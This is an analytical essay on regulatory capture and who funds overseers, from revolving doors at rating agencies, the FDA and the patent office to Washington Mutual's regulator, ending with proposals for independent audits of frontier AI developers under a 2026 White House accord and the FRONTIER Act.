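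Kempf (2019), in *The Job Rating Game*, linked the careers of 245 Moody's analysts to 24,406 ratings of mortgage securities and similar products issued between 2000 and 2009. Of the analysts, 27% later joined a prestigious investment bank that sold securities Moody's rated. Analysts who were one standard deviation more accurate than their peers were 5.5 percentage points more likely to be hired by such a bank, an increase of 78%. Rating a particular bank's deals generously also raised an analyst's chance of a job at that bank, although being generous in general did not help.

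Kempf also estimated how the prospect of being hired by a bank affects analysts' effort, using swings in banks' demand for staff and the departures of colleagues who had started at Moody's in the same year. A one-standard-deviation rise in the likelihood of being hired improved accuracy by 38% to 44%. However, she compared analysts with others at Moody's who rated the same kind of product. If the whole firm was inflating its ratings of mortgage securities, the more accurate analysts may still have been too generous.

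Cornaggia, Cornaggia and Xia (2016), in *Revolving doors on Wall Street*, compared analysts' corporate ratings with other agencies' ratings of the same firms. Analysts inflated their ratings of future employers before switching jobs, but there was no sign that they inflated ratings of the other firms they covered. Tabakovic and Wollmann describe the effect as modest, at roughly a tenth of a standard deviation in ratings.

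| Who moved | General performance before leaving | Treatment of the future employer |
|---|---|---|
| SEC lawyers | Tougher, if they joined specialist defence firms | Not directly tested |
| Patent examiners | Granted somewhat more patents to everyone | 12.6–17.6% more patents |
| Moody's analysts, securitized debt | More accurate than their peers | Generosity to a bank raised the chance of a job there |
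| Analysts, corporate debt | No inflation of other firms' ratings | Modestly inflated ratings |

The larger effect among patent examiners may reflect how much freedom they have. A supervisor must sign off on their decisions, but Tabakovic and Wollmann describe this approval as mostly a "rubber stamp".

A complete ban on moving to industry would stop these favours, but it would also remove a reason to work hard and discourage able people from joining the overseer. Kempf suggests that a narrower ban, covering only firms an analyst has recently rated, would do less harm. The work can also be checked afterwards. The Dodd-Frank Act requires a rating agency to review whether a conflict of interest influenced a rating when an analyst leaves for a company they helped rate in the previous year.

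### Where FDA drug reviewers go

In 2016 two cancer doctors, Jeffrey Bien and Vinay Prasad, tried to trace 55 FDA reviewers who had worked on approvals of drugs for cancer and blood diseases between 2001 and 2010. At least 15 had left to work or consult for drug companies (Mezher, *FDA and the Public Interest*, 2016). The number may be higher, because the researchers could not find out where eight had gone. They did not examine whether the reviewers who left had been more lenient.

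*The FDA Revolving Door*, a doctoral dissertation by Yang (2023), covers 724 reviewers and 1,121 applications from 2009 to 2019. Yang found that 19.6% of the reviewers moved to companies that had submitted drugs in that period. Those who left were no more likely than others to be involved in approving a drug in the first round. Junior reviewers who later left for industry spent longer on their reviews, which Yang interprets as an effort to show skill. Drugs reviewed by senior staff who later left had more reports of side effects after approval, which she interprets as leniency.

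The finding about senior reviewers fits the worry that people with more power have more to offer a future employer, but it is weaker evidence than the patent findings. Several reviewers work on each application and decide together, so a drug's later problems are hard to attribute to one of them. Side-effect reports are also an imperfect measure of safety, as they were in Olson's study of review speed.

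Senior departures attract the most attention. Patrizia Cavazzoni, who directed the FDA's main drug centre, left on January 18, 2025 and became Pfizer's chief medical officer a month later, according to BioSpace's *FDA Job Cuts, Key Departures Bring ‘Revolving Door’ Debate Front and Center*. She had worked at Pfizer before. The European Medicines Agency, which assesses drugs for the EU, requires former staff to report new jobs for two years after they leave. Its director can forbid them to take work related to what they did in their last three years at the agency.

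### Staff on loan from industry

Britain's Takeover Panel, which polices how companies bid for one another, has some of its staff on secondment from the law firms, accountants and investment banks that advise on takeovers. Bids move quickly, and the panel often has to rule while a deal is under way. The main argument for these secondments is that people who have recently worked on such deals know what bankers and lawyers are trying to do and can answer in time.

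Several safeguards limit the risk. Disclosing confidential information the panel has obtained can be a criminal offence under the Companies Act 2006. A party can challenge a ruling by the panel's staff before a separate hearings committee, and then before an appeal board. These safeguards work best against a leak or an obviously biased ruling, because someone can identify the wrong and complain. They are less useful if secondees share an assumption that suits all advisers, since no adviser would appeal.

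A secondee has a job to return to, so may feel less need to win favour than a patent examiner hoping for a job offer. But the secondee knows which firm will decide their next promotion, and the KPMG leak showed how valuable inside knowledge of an overseer's plans can be to such a firm.

Experience in industry does not necessarily make officials lenient. deHaan and colleagues found no systematic difference in results between SEC lawyers who had come from private law firms and those who had not, though they had data on earlier careers for only a smaller set of cases. The finding may not apply to staff on loan from industry, because the lawyers in the study had left their firms.

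### Government AI institutes

Governments that test advanced AI models recruit from the companies that build them. Geoffrey Irving, chief scientist of Britain's AI Security Institute in 2025, had worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and Jade Leung, its chief technology officer, had worked at OpenAI. Paul Christiano, the first head of AI safety at the American institute, had led research at OpenAI on making language models behave as intended. Few other employers could have given them comparable experience, and an institute without such people might be as outmatched as the offshore drilling regulator was.

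The institutes also need the developers' cooperation to test a model before its release. In August 2024 OpenAI and Anthropic each agreed to give the American institute access to major new models before and after their public release. The government renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025 and kept using voluntary agreements.

An overseer that relies on companies for voluntary access can be influenced much as one that relies on them for fees. Taxpayers fund the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), but a developer that dislikes its findings could offer it less time with the next model, or a less revealing version. This gives CAISI a reason to soften its findings, but does not show that it has done so. Cooperation has also produced useful results. In 2025 CAISI found two security flaws in OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent, which the company then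 fixed.

In September 2025, CAISI evaluated models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek without needing permission, because anyone could download them and CAISI ran them on its own servers. The EU's AI Act lets the European Commission demand access to a general-purpose model for evaluation and fine a developer that refuses. This legal right makes it harder for a developer to punish an unwelcome finding, but the Commission still needs staff who know what to look for.

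## Concentration of an overseer's revenue in a few firms

Revenue concentration is the degree to which an overseer's income comes from a few of the firms it oversees. It is a better guide to the pressure one firm can apply than the total share of income that comes from industry. Suppose one overseer is funded entirely by 200 firms paying equal shares, while another gets 80% of its income from taxes and 20% from a single firm. The first gets five times as large a share of its income from industry, but it loses only 0.5% of its income if a firm leaves after an unwelcome verdict. The second loses 20% if its one paying firm leaves, and may have to dismiss staff.

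### Why size can protect an auditor

The classic version of this argument is in *Auditor size and audit quality* (DeAngelo, 1981). An auditor spends a lot in the first year learning how a new client works. Later audits cost it less than they would cost a rival, so it earns a profit that it would lose if the client left. A client can exploit this by threatening to leave. But an auditor that gives in to one client and gets caught may lose others too, so its profits from those other clients act as a bond against cheating. A large firm has a bigger bond and needs each client less, so it should be more independent than a small one.

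The inequality F > p × L can express this. Let s be the client's share of the auditor's profits. If the client is certain to leave a strict auditor, and exposure is certain to cost a lenient auditor all its clients, leniency pays when

s > p.

Leniency toward a client that supplies 0.5% of an overseer's profits can be worthwhile only if the chance of exposure is below 0.5%, but that threshold rises to 30% for a client that supplies 30%.

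A client may not leave a strict auditor, and exposure may not destroy a lenient auditor's business. Arthur Andersen collapsed after Enron, but the big rating agencies still dominate their market after the financial crisis. If a client would leave a strict auditor with probability c, and exposure would cost a lenient one a fraction k of its business, leniency pays when c × s > p × k, where s is the client's share of the auditor's profits and p is the chance of exposure. If exposure has a 5% chance and would cost a fifth of the business, a client that is sure to leave needs to supply only a little over 1% of profits to make leniency pay. Being large therefore does much less to keep an overseer strict if it can survive a scandal.

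### Two measures of concentration

The simplest measure is the largest payer's share. Another is the sum of the squares of all the payers' shares, which economists call the Herfindahl-Hirschman index and use mainly to study competition:

H = s₁² + s₂² + s₃² + …

If five firms supply 50%, 20%, 15%, 10% and 5% of an overseer's income, H (the sum of the squared shares) is 0.25 + 0.04 + 0.0225 + 0.01 + 0.0025 = 0.325. Dividing 1 by H gives the number of equal payers that would produce the same concentration, here about three.

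The largest share shows how much revenue one firm could withdraw, while H, the sum of the squared shares, also reflects how much a few firms could withdraw together. Suppose one overseer gets 30%, 30%, 30% and 10% of its revenue from four firms, and another gets 30% from one firm and 1% from each of 70 others. The largest share is 30% for both, but H is 0.28 for the first, equivalent to about four equal payers, and 0.097 for the second, equivalent to about ten. Companies with the same owner should count as one payer in both measures.

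Both measures can mislead if they use the whole firm's income. A client that pays $40 million to an audit firm with revenue of $10 billion would provide only 0.4% of the firm's revenue, but if the local office earns $160 million, the client would provide a quarter of that office's revenue. The partner in charge may have few other clients, so losing this one could end the partner's career, as losing Enron might have for the partner who handled it.

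Choi, Kim and colleagues (2010), in *Audit Office Size, Audit Quality, and Audit Pricing*, used American audits from 2000 to 2005 to test whether the size of the local office affected audit quality, as well as the size of the firm. They found better audits at larger offices. This fits DeAngelo's argument applied to offices, but larger offices also have more specialists to consult, which could improve audits even if no client had any leverage over the auditor.

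### Washington Mutual and the Office of Thrift Supervision

Congress created the Office of Thrift Supervision (OTS) in 1989 to supervise thrifts, which are savings banks that make mainly home loans. OTS charged each thrift a fee twice a year based on its size, condition and complexity. The largest, Washington Mutual (WaMu), paid at least $30 million a year between 2003 and 2008, or 12–15% of the agency's revenue, according to *Wall Street and the Financial Crisis*, a 2011 report by the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations. OTS oversaw about 765 thrifts in 2009, so WaMu's share was roughly a hundred times what it would have been if every thrift had paid the same amount.

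The sum of squared shares (H) would have shown little of the regulator's dependence on WaMu. If WaMu paid 15% and the other thrifts split the rest evenly, H would have been only 0.023, the same as with about 43 equal payers. The fees of other large thrifts would have raised H somewhat. The largest share is a more useful measure for a regulator with one dominant payer and hundreds of small ones.

A thrift had to pay OTS, but it could switch to a different regulator by exchanging its charter for that of an ordinary bank. Banks could also switch to OTS. In March 2007 Countrywide, one of the country's biggest mortgage lenders, moved to OTS from the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks.

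From 2004 to 2008, OTS examiners identified more than 500 serious deficiencies at WaMu and its subprime lender, Long Beach. According to the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations, the agency's staff did not discuss formal action against the bank among themselves until 2008. OTS rated WaMu 2 on a scale from 1 (best) to 5 until February 2008, when heavy losses had begun. It agreed to lower the rating to 4 only on September 18, 2008, a week before it seized the bank. With $307 billion in assets, WaMu was the largest bank failure in American history.

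Emails show that in May 2007 OTS's director, John Reich, cancelled lunch with a colleague to eat with WaMu's chief executive, whose bank he called "my largest constituent". He later told the Senate that he had picked up this use of "constituent" on Capitol Hill, which is plausible, since he had worked there as a staff member for nearly 12 years (Reich, 2010, *Statement of John M. Reich*). In July 2008 he apologized twice to the chief executive for emailing the news that OTS would require a memorandum of understanding, a mild, unpublished form of enforcement. He admitted that outsiders would probably be surprised that WaMu did not already have one. OTS took two more months to impose the memorandum.

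OTS also defended WaMu's products when federal regulators were drafting joint guidance on risky mortgages in 2006, arguing for looser standards and using WaMu's data as support. After the guidance took effect that October, OTS told WaMu that the guidance was flexible. WaMu had calculated that following it could cut the volume of one important type of loan by a third, and its chief risk officer advised waiting until regulators or public relations required a change.

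### Were the fees to blame?

The subcommittee wrote only that OTS's dependence on WaMu "may have" given the agency a reason to avoid enforcement, and it found no official who admitted to such a motive. James Vanasek, a former chief risk officer at WaMu, wondered whether OTS could have survived the bank's failure. If officials considered that risk, it should also have given them a reason to make WaMu safer, since a failed bank pays no fees. But enforcement might have led the bank to switch regulators immediately, while its loans could take years to go bad.

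Several facts point to other causes. The OCC also relied on fees, yet Vanasek and another WaMu risk officer, Ronald Cathcart, had found it tougher when they worked at banks it supervised. WaMu made money until late 2007, and examiners found it hard to justify punishing a profitable bank. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which insures deposits and was WaMu's secondary regulator, did not challenge the rating of 2 before 2008.

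OTS was just as lenient with IndyMac, a thrift with about a tenth of WaMu's assets. If OTS had been lenient with WaMu mainly because WaMu supplied an exceptional share of its revenue, it should have been noticeably stricter with smaller thrifts. Its leniency toward both could have come from a general fear that thrifts would change charters or from a belief in letting banks correct their own mistakes. Stricter supervision might not have saved WaMu. The Los Angeles Times' *Regulators did little to halt reckless practices at WaMu* notes that neither the Senate panel nor the government's inspectors general blamed the bank's failure on regulators.

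Congress abolished OTS in the Dodd-Frank Act, and the OCC and the FDIC took over supervision of its thrifts in July 2011. In *The Death of a Regulator*, Granja and Leuz (2022) compared these thrifts with other banks in the same areas whose regulators had not changed. Former OTS banks became more likely to recognize losses on bad loans, and the new supervisors more often required better risk management in their formal agreements. Under this stricter supervision, the former OTS banks increased their small-business lending by about 10% on average, although those with less capital reduced it.

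This is good evidence that OTS had been lenient, but weaker evidence that concentrated fees were the reason. WaMu had been gone for almost three years when the new supervisors took over, so its fees cannot directly explain why the remaining thrifts still had so much to correct. Granja and Leuz also found that changes of charter were rare before and after OTS was abolished. A threat to leave can influence a regulator even if no firm carries it out, but with so few changes it is harder to know how seriously OTS took the possibility.

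Federal and state examiners take turns inspecting many state-chartered banks on a fixed schedule. *Inconsistent Regulators* (Agarwal, Lucca and colleagues, 2013) used this rotation to compare how the two applied the same rules to the same bank, which removes the problem that banks may choose lenient regulators. Federal examiners downgraded banks about twice as often as state examiners did. Sumit Agarwal's summary, *Are State Regulators Too Lax?* (2012), suggests that state departments may cater to local banks partly because they rely on the banks' fees.

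The rotation shows that state examiners were more lenient, but not why. State officials may worry more about what a downgrade would do to local borrowers, or they may have fewer experienced staff. Comparing state departments that get different shares of their income from their largest bank would test the effect of concentration more directly.

### Ratings for the largest issuers

Rating agencies provide more direct evidence because some clients bring them far more income than others. *Credit Ratings and the Evolution of the Mortgage-Backed Securities Market* (He, Qian and Strahan, 2010) compared private mortgage securities sold by large and small issuers between 2000 and 2006. Agencies rated a larger share of each deal AAA when the issuer was large, leaving a smaller share as junior debt to absorb losses.

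When the market turned, prices fell further for large issuers' securities than for those of small issuers, in both the AAA tranches and the lower ones. This suggests that safer mortgages did not justify the large issuers' favourable treatment. The difference was concentrated in securities issued from 2004 to 2006. He and colleagues concluded that the rating agencies had favoured large issuers. Prices are an imperfect test, because investors may also have worried that a large issuer in financial trouble would manage its existing loans badly.

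An issuer's size is also only a rough guide to how much a rating agency depends on it. *Structured Debt Ratings* (Hau and Efing, 2015) instead measures how much securitization business each issuer brought to each agency. It finds that agencies gave better ratings to issuers that brought them more business, after allowing for permanent differences between issuers and for many influences on credit risk. The effect was larger for very complex deals and during the credit boom, when errors were harder to detect. An issuer's general quality cannot easily explain this result, though issuers may have sent more business to agencies whose methods they already liked.

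### Legal limits

Some rules limit how much of an overseer's income may come from one client. The SEC prohibits rating agencies from exceeding its limit, a rule Egan-Jones has tried to escape. The European Union's 2014 audit regulation and the international ethics code for accountants, as revised in 2021, set fee thresholds for audits of listed companies and other businesses of public importance. Crossing these thresholds leads first to disclosure or outside review.

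| Rule | Client's share of income | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| SEC rule for rating agencies | 10% or more of net revenue in the last financial year | The agency may not issue or maintain ratings that the client requested |
| EU audit regulation | More than 15% of total fees in each of three consecutive years | The auditor tells the client's audit committee, which considers an outside review; the auditor may stay at most two more years |
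| International ethics code | More than 15% of total fees in two consecutive years | The auditor tells the client's board and considers an outside review; it normally leaves after five years |

The SEC's rule acts sooner, but it restricts small agencies most. An agency with revenue of $20 million reaches the limit with a $2 million client, while one with $3 billion could accept almost $300 million from one client. In 2017 Egan-Jones sought business from a client whose fees it knew might exceed the limit. It labelled the $538,000 excess as refundable in a footnote to its accounts, but the SEC found that the money still counted, according to SEC Actions' *Ratings Firm Egan-Jones Sanctioned by SEC*.

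Lawmakers do not appear to have derived any of these thresholds from evidence. Hau and Efing found that favours grew with the amount of business rather than beginning at 10% or 15%. Under the inequality c × s > p × k, the share at which leniency pays also depends on how likely exposure is and how much it would cost. That share was about 1% in the earlier example, but it is 20% if a client has an even chance of leaving and exposure has a 20% chance and would cost half the business. A fixed limit is easy to enforce and stops the most extreme dependence, but an overseer just below it is not necessarily independent.

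All three rules measure a client's share of revenue across the whole agency or audit firm, so they can miss a team or office that depends on one client for its income. More detailed figures should be easy to collect. The Code of Federal Regulations already requires American rating agencies to give the SEC a yearly list of their 20 largest issuers and subscribers by revenue. The SEC could ask for the same list for each type of security.

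A public regulator can't drop its largest firm as a client, so it needs a different remedy. WaMu provided 12–15% of OTS's revenue, which would have exceeded the limit for rating agencies, but OTS could hardly have refused to supervise it. Governments can instead stop banks from choosing their regulator. *Reverse Regulatory Arbitrage*, by Henderson and Tung, goes further and proposes an auction in which examiners choose the banks they will supervise and receive financial rewards for avoiding bank failures.

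### Concentration as an indicator of capture

A high figure can reflect the small number of firms in an industry rather than a problem with the regulator. If an industry's four firms are the only funders of a levy, the largest contributor must supply at least a quarter of it, and the Herfindahl index (H) cannot fall below 0.25, even if the regulator is strict. Comparing each firm's share of the levy with its share of the industry's sales would show whether the fee system adds to the existing concentration.

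A large share also matters less if the firm cannot withdraw it, as with the FDA's fees, or if the overseer has a large reserve, as FINRA does. But a firm may still be able to avoid a compulsory fee. Every thrift had to pay OTS's fees, for example, but could stop by converting to another type of bank.

Low concentration can be equally misleading. An agency with many small clients can still depend on one product, and the clients who buy it may all want the same favour. Measures of client concentration would therefore miss the pattern described earlier, in which rating agencies gave the most generous ratings to whichever type of debt earned them the most.

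Fee data also leave out jobs and personal ties. Lim, Hagendorff and Armitage (2023), in *Regulatory Connections and Public Subsidies*, report that nearly one in three US banks has a director who used to work for a bank regulator or has advised one. They found that regulators disciplined these banks less effectively, and they attribute this more to bias in the banks' favour than to an exchange of favours. *A Regulator's Career Option* (2026) models an official's chance of a job at a regulated firm as a financial option. The official gains if the firm thrives but loses comparatively little if it fails, which makes the firm's risk-taking more attractive to the official.

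The money a bank spends on lobbying does not go to its regulator. A Cato Institute research brief on US banks around the financial crisis estimates that lobbying reduced a bank's chance of a severe enforcement action by 44.7%. Banks that lobby may also have better lawyers and compliance staff, so some of the difference might have existed without lobbying.

Firms can also help an overseer by doing some of its work. OTS kept its own records of whether other thrifts had corrected the problems its examiners found, but for WaMu it relied on the bank's internal tracking system. In 2006 that system stopped marking repeated findings, and government inspectors later could not use it to determine what had happened to many of them. Relying on the bank's system saved OTS some work and left WaMu in control of the evidence about its own progress, but it would not have changed the bank's share of OTS's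 fees.

Concentration is therefore more useful for deciding which overseers to check than for proving capture. If one firm supplies a large share of an overseer's income and could take it elsewhere, someone who does not depend on that income should re-examine a sample of the overseer's decisions about the firm. The FDIC was in a position to do this for WaMu, and its internal ratings from 2004 to 2008 indicated more risk than OTS's. But when the FDIC asked to examine WaMu's loan files in April 2007, OTS refused. Federal regulators agreed on stronger terms for such examinations in July 2010, nearly two years after WaMu failed.

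## Who pays for the oversight of AI developers

Only a few companies can afford to build the most capable AI models, so anyone who earns a living by checking those models has few possible clients. The companies now do most of the checking themselves.

### Who tests AI models now

Developers usually release a new model with a system card that describes the model and how they tested it. *Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?*, a 2026 study, traced every evaluation cited in 75 public system cards to the organization that carried it out and to that organization's funders. Developers ran 68% of the 519 evaluations themselves. Outsiders ran the other 166 or so, an average of just over two per card.

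The same outside evaluators appeared in several developers' cards, and some received money from developers they help evaluate. Funding for the evaluations came largely from a small group of philanthropic, corporate and government sources, and was significantly more concentrated than a random allocation would produce. Random allocation is a weak comparison, however, because few donors take any interest in testing AI. An evaluator that depends on a philanthropist rather than a developer may neglect subjects its main donor finds unimportant, but it has little reason to go easy on a particular company unless the donor has a stake in it.

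The study could count only the funding that evaluators and funders disclose. Developers also choose which evaluations to cite, so a card may omit an outside test whose results the developer disliked. A developer has to test a model throughout its training, much as a company has to keep its own accounts, so a high share of internal testing is not alarming by itself. Whether outsiders can check the results matters more.

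| Who does the checking | Who pays | Who decides whether it happens |
|---|---|---|
| The developer's own staff | The developer | The developer |
| Non-profit evaluators | Donors and governments, sometimes developers | The evaluator, but the developer controls access to unreleased models |
| Commercial assessors | Usually the developer | The developer |
| Government institutes | Taxpayers | The developer, unless the law gives the government access |

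Some evaluators refuse developers' money. METR, a non-profit that measures what AI models can do, has said it takes no payment from developers for its evaluations, though it has accepted free use of their models. Refusing fees removes one reason for leniency, but METR still needs developers to give it access to their models.

Developers usually grant access to confidential information through individual contracts whose terms the public rarely sees, according to *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026). A developer can therefore influence when an assessment takes place, what it covers and whether the results are published. The paper proposes four levels of assurance for AI audits. At the lower levels, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them. At the highest, they could rule out significant deception by the company, but nobody yet knows how to carry out such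 an audit.

Commercial firms are also entering the field. The accountants' association AICPA and the certification company AIUC recently began offering a joint service that combines an established examination of a company's controls with quarterly technical tests of AI agents.

### The White House accord

On September 29, 2026, President Trump and executives of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, his administration's term for AI. The companies were Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI, which the White House now lists as SpaceX. The accord calls for four layers of control, as described by Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*:

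1. Internal controls monitor a model's abilities and behaviour during training and use.
2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses the controls.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from the other three layers and oversees the company's response.

The accord creates no legal duties. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that Trump called it "morally binding" and praised the companies' "tremendous self-policing". Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called the accord only "a start". The text mentions that laws or regulations might follow.

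The accord set no dates, but on December 3 the companies met the administration's AI task force and agreed to hire their external auditors by December 31. They also aim to have the board committees meet by January 31, 2027 to review compliance, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work, as Stan (2026) notes in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*.

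Each company hires its own auditor, so it presumably chooses the auditor and agrees the fee. Under the published commitments, the auditor's reports go to the independent board committee. Unlike the rules for listed companies' financial audits, the commitments do not require that committee to choose the auditor. They also do not set a minimum level of access for the auditor, and none of the four layers involves publishing the findings.

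Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, adds that the accord does not define who qualifies as an assessor, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. A company could hire the firm that helped design its controls, or agree on a scope that leaves out the largest risks. Two companies could therefore keep the same promise with audits of very different quality. The accord does leave these points undefined, though Desai runs a firm that sells AI assurance and would probably gain from rules favouring accredited assessors.

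The companies are due to hire auditors a month before their January 31 deadline for adopting minimum internal standards for their controls. Some may therefore have to agree on an audit's scope and price before they have decided what the auditor will measure them against. Because the companies set the standards themselves, a favourable report could mean only that a company met a low standard.

Even a weak audit may have some value, because directors who have received a written warning will find it hard to claim after an accident that they knew nothing about the problem. But the auditor has to be willing to write the warning, and an auditor that wants another contract has a reason to phrase it gently.

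### What the FRONTIER Act would require

The *FRONTIER Act*, a bipartisan House bill that Jay Obernolte introduced in July 2026, would require outside checks. It will lapse unless it becomes law before the current Congress ends in early January 2027.

The bill covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and creates two separate checks. These checks deal mainly with catastrophic risk, such as a single incident in which a model materially contributes to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of property damage.

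| | Compliance audit | Independent verification |
|---|---|---|
| Which developers | Over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years | Over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years |
| What the examiner judges | Whether the developer followed its own published safety framework | Whether the framework and the developer's practices are adequate |
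| How often | Every year | Continuously, with a report at least every six months |
| Who chooses the examiner | The developer | The developer, from a licensed list |
| Limits on payment | Payment may not depend on the results | None in the bill; regulations would cover conflicts of interest |
| Financial ties | Neither side may have a financial interest in the other | The examiner reports its funding sources and must show independence from the industry |

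Private bodies called independent verification organizations (IVOs) would carry out the second check. A new under secretary at the Commerce Department would license them and could write minimum requirements for developers' frameworks, so developers could not set their own targets as freely as under the accord.

Auditors could see much more than the accord guarantees. A developer would have to give compliance auditors and IVOs access to the records, staff and systems they reasonably need. It could impose security measures, such as making compliance auditors read documents on its premises, but an IVO would have to describe any important limit on its access in its report.

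The IVO would send its report to the under secretary and the developer at the same time, so the developer could not withhold a bad report or negotiate changes to the finished report before the government saw it. If an IVO concluded that a model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have 72 hours to refer the matter to the commerce secretary, who could suspend the model's use.

The ban on paying compliance auditors based on what they find prevents only the most obvious form of influence. An auditor paid a flat fee still loses next year's fee if the developer hires another auditor. The bill also does not define "financial interest". Owning shares would presumably count, but a developer's donation to a non-profit auditor might not.

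The main problem for IVOs is that they would have few clients. Suppose six developers are large enough to need an IVO, and three IVOs share them equally. Each client would then supply half of an IVO's income from this work. An IVO whose clients all paid the same amount would need at least 11 of them to stay below the SEC's 10% limit for rating agencies. Other work could reduce this dependence, but much of that work might also come from AI companies.

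The under secretary would have to revoke an IVO's licence if models it had verified proved inadequately protected, unless the IVO had identified the problem and the developer had failed to make the recommended corrections. Losing a licence could end the IVO's business, a much larger penalty than the big rating agencies suffered after 2008, but it may still not be enough to deter leniency. If an IVO gets half its profits from one client (s = 0.5) and thinks that client has an even chance of leaving if it is strict (c = 0.5), the earlier inequality, c × s > p × k, implies that it gains from leniency unless the chance of exposure (p) exceeds 25%. This assumes the IVO would lose everything if exposed (k = 1).

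The bill would also protect IVOs from most lawsuits. If a model an IVO had assessed contributed to a catastrophe, only people seriously injured through the IVO's willful misconduct, or representatives of those injured or killed by it, could sue, and they would need clear and convincing evidence. Firms may need some protection to take on the work, since damages from one catastrophe could exceed everything an auditor owns. Brundage and colleagues also want legal protection for auditors, but only for those that follow established good practice. The bill would generally protect any IVO that held a licence when it made its assessment, so the main penalty for carelessness would be losing that licence.

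The GAO would report to Congress every year on how many IVOs exist, whether they can meet demand, and how independent they are from the AI industry. These reports would be more useful if they included each IVO's income from its largest clients.

Developers would pay a registration fee, but the bill limits it to the cost of running the register. Congress would presumably have to fund the supervision of IVOs, so the supervisor could have the same trouble with annual budgets as the PCAOB.

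The bill would also bar states from imposing their own obligations on developers for audits of catastrophic AI risks. According to the Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary FRONTIER Act*, the provision targets laws in states such as California, New York and Illinois. States would find it harder to correct weaknesses in the federal system.

### The case for competing verifiers

The idea behind IVOs is that governments should decide how safe AI needs to be and let private bodies work out how to verify it. Gillian Hadfield has developed this approach as "regulatory markets", in which developers must buy oversight from private regulators that the government licenses. Dean Ball favours a version called "private governance", which Fathom, a non-profit, has turned into model legislation. *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*, a critical essay from AI Frontiers republished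 by the Institute for Law and AI, describes all three.

Advocates of private verifiers argue that legislators and agencies understand advanced AI less well than the companies building it, and that fixed rules soon become outdated. They say private verifiers would work closer to the technology, and that competition would push them to improve their methods. The offshore drilling regulator's failures make this a serious argument.

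Several states have taken up the idea of independent verification organizations (IVOs). A 2026 Connecticut law creates a multi-year pilot in which the state's consumer protection department may approve up to five IVOs. A company certified by an IVO would have an advantage in court but could still be held liable. The pilot might survive the FRONTIER Act's limits on state obligations because it relies on incentives. Virginia has told a state commission to study IVOs.

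California's SB 813, which Fathom backed, would have let AI developers gain protection from lawsuits over harm by meeting the standards of a private organization accredited by the state's attorney general. The bill failed in the 2026 session, but similar proposals are likely to return.

AI Frontiers objects that developers would typically choose and pay the bodies that certify them. Competition among these bodies might produce better tests or certificates that are easier to get. The outcome depends largely on why developers want certification. If customers and insurers can tell a careful verifier from a careless one, developers have some reason to pay for the careful one. If the main benefit is legal protection, any approved certificate will do, much as any accepted credit rating satisfies capital rules.

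Ball compares private governance to bank supervision, but Washington Mutual's experience shows that fee-funded bank supervisors can be lenient too.

Licensing is the advocates' best answer to this objection. A government that quickly revokes the licenses of lenient verifiers could keep the benefits of competition while preventing verifiers from competing on leniency. But it would have to recognize leniency before a disaster, and catastrophic AI failures are too rare to be a regular test of verifiers. Officials would have to repeat some assessments themselves or pay someone else to do so, which requires much of the expertise that advocates say governments lack.

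### Other ways to pay for audits

Brundage and colleagues favour private auditors but think that securing their independence needs urgent work. They recommend disclosure of financial relationships, standard contract terms to stop companies from shopping for a favourable auditor, and waiting periods for people who move between the industry and auditing. They also call for research into ways of paying auditors that make them less dependent on the companies they examine. They do not commit to a particular payment method in their eight recommended next steps, though one step would create a body like the PCAOB to oversee auditors.

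Many of the paper's dozens of authors work for organizations that evaluate, certify or insure AI, and they would gain from more demand for audits. Ball is also an author, so someone can support private verifiers and still be concerned about who pays them.

| Arrangement | Who pays | Who chooses the examiner | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Central pool | Developers or donors, through a shared fund | The fund's managers, or a lottery | Contributors may control the fund or stop paying |
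| Compulsory levy | Developers, by law | The law assigns a public body | Politicians may cut the budget |
| Compulsory insurance | Developers, through premiums | The insurer, which the developer chooses | The insurer cares only about losses it covers |
| Public funding | Taxpayers | The government | Budgets are uncertain, and pay may be too low to attract experts |

A central pool would break the link between an auditor's verdict and its next contract, as it did in the Gujarat trial. But if six companies contributed equally and voluntarily, any one of them could remove a sixth of the fund's income by leaving. Contributions would need to be compulsory, and someone other than the contributors would have to run the fund.

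Developers could reasonably object to a lottery that gives auditors they didn't choose access to their most valuable secrets. The fund could draw only from auditors that had passed security checks, and could let a developer reject one for a specific conflict of interest, such as work for a competitor. An unlimited right to reject auditors would give developers back much of their power to choose them.

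A levy could raise substantial sums without burdening small developers. A company that barely met the FRONTIER Act's higher spending threshold would spend an average of about $3.3 billion a year on AI, so a 1% levy on that spending would raise $33 million. Six such companies would pay $200 million a year, more than half of the PCAOB's proposed 2027 budget. Fixing the rate for several years would avoid an annual budget fight, though Congress could still repeal the levy.

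AI Frontiers proposes compulsory liability insurance instead. An insurer that underestimates a developer's risk has to pay for the resulting harm, so it has a financial reason to examine the developer carefully. It can also charge careless developers more. Developers may still shop among insurers, but an insurer that ignores danger to win business risks its own money.

Insurance is more promising for common, moderate harms than for catastrophes. Suppose an accident would cause $50 billion of harm, and a policy covers only the first $1 billion. A $20 million inspection programme that cut the yearly chance of the accident by one percentage point would save society an average of $500 million a year, but it would save the insurer only $10 million, so the insurer would not pay for it. Requiring more cover would help if insurers were willing to sell it, but some have asked regulators about excluding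 AI risks from their policies, a question that Brundage and colleagues want governments to settle quickly.

A publicly funded examiner takes no money from developers but can still depend on them for staff and access, as the government institutes do. A legal right to examine models would do more for the institutes' independence than another change in their funding.

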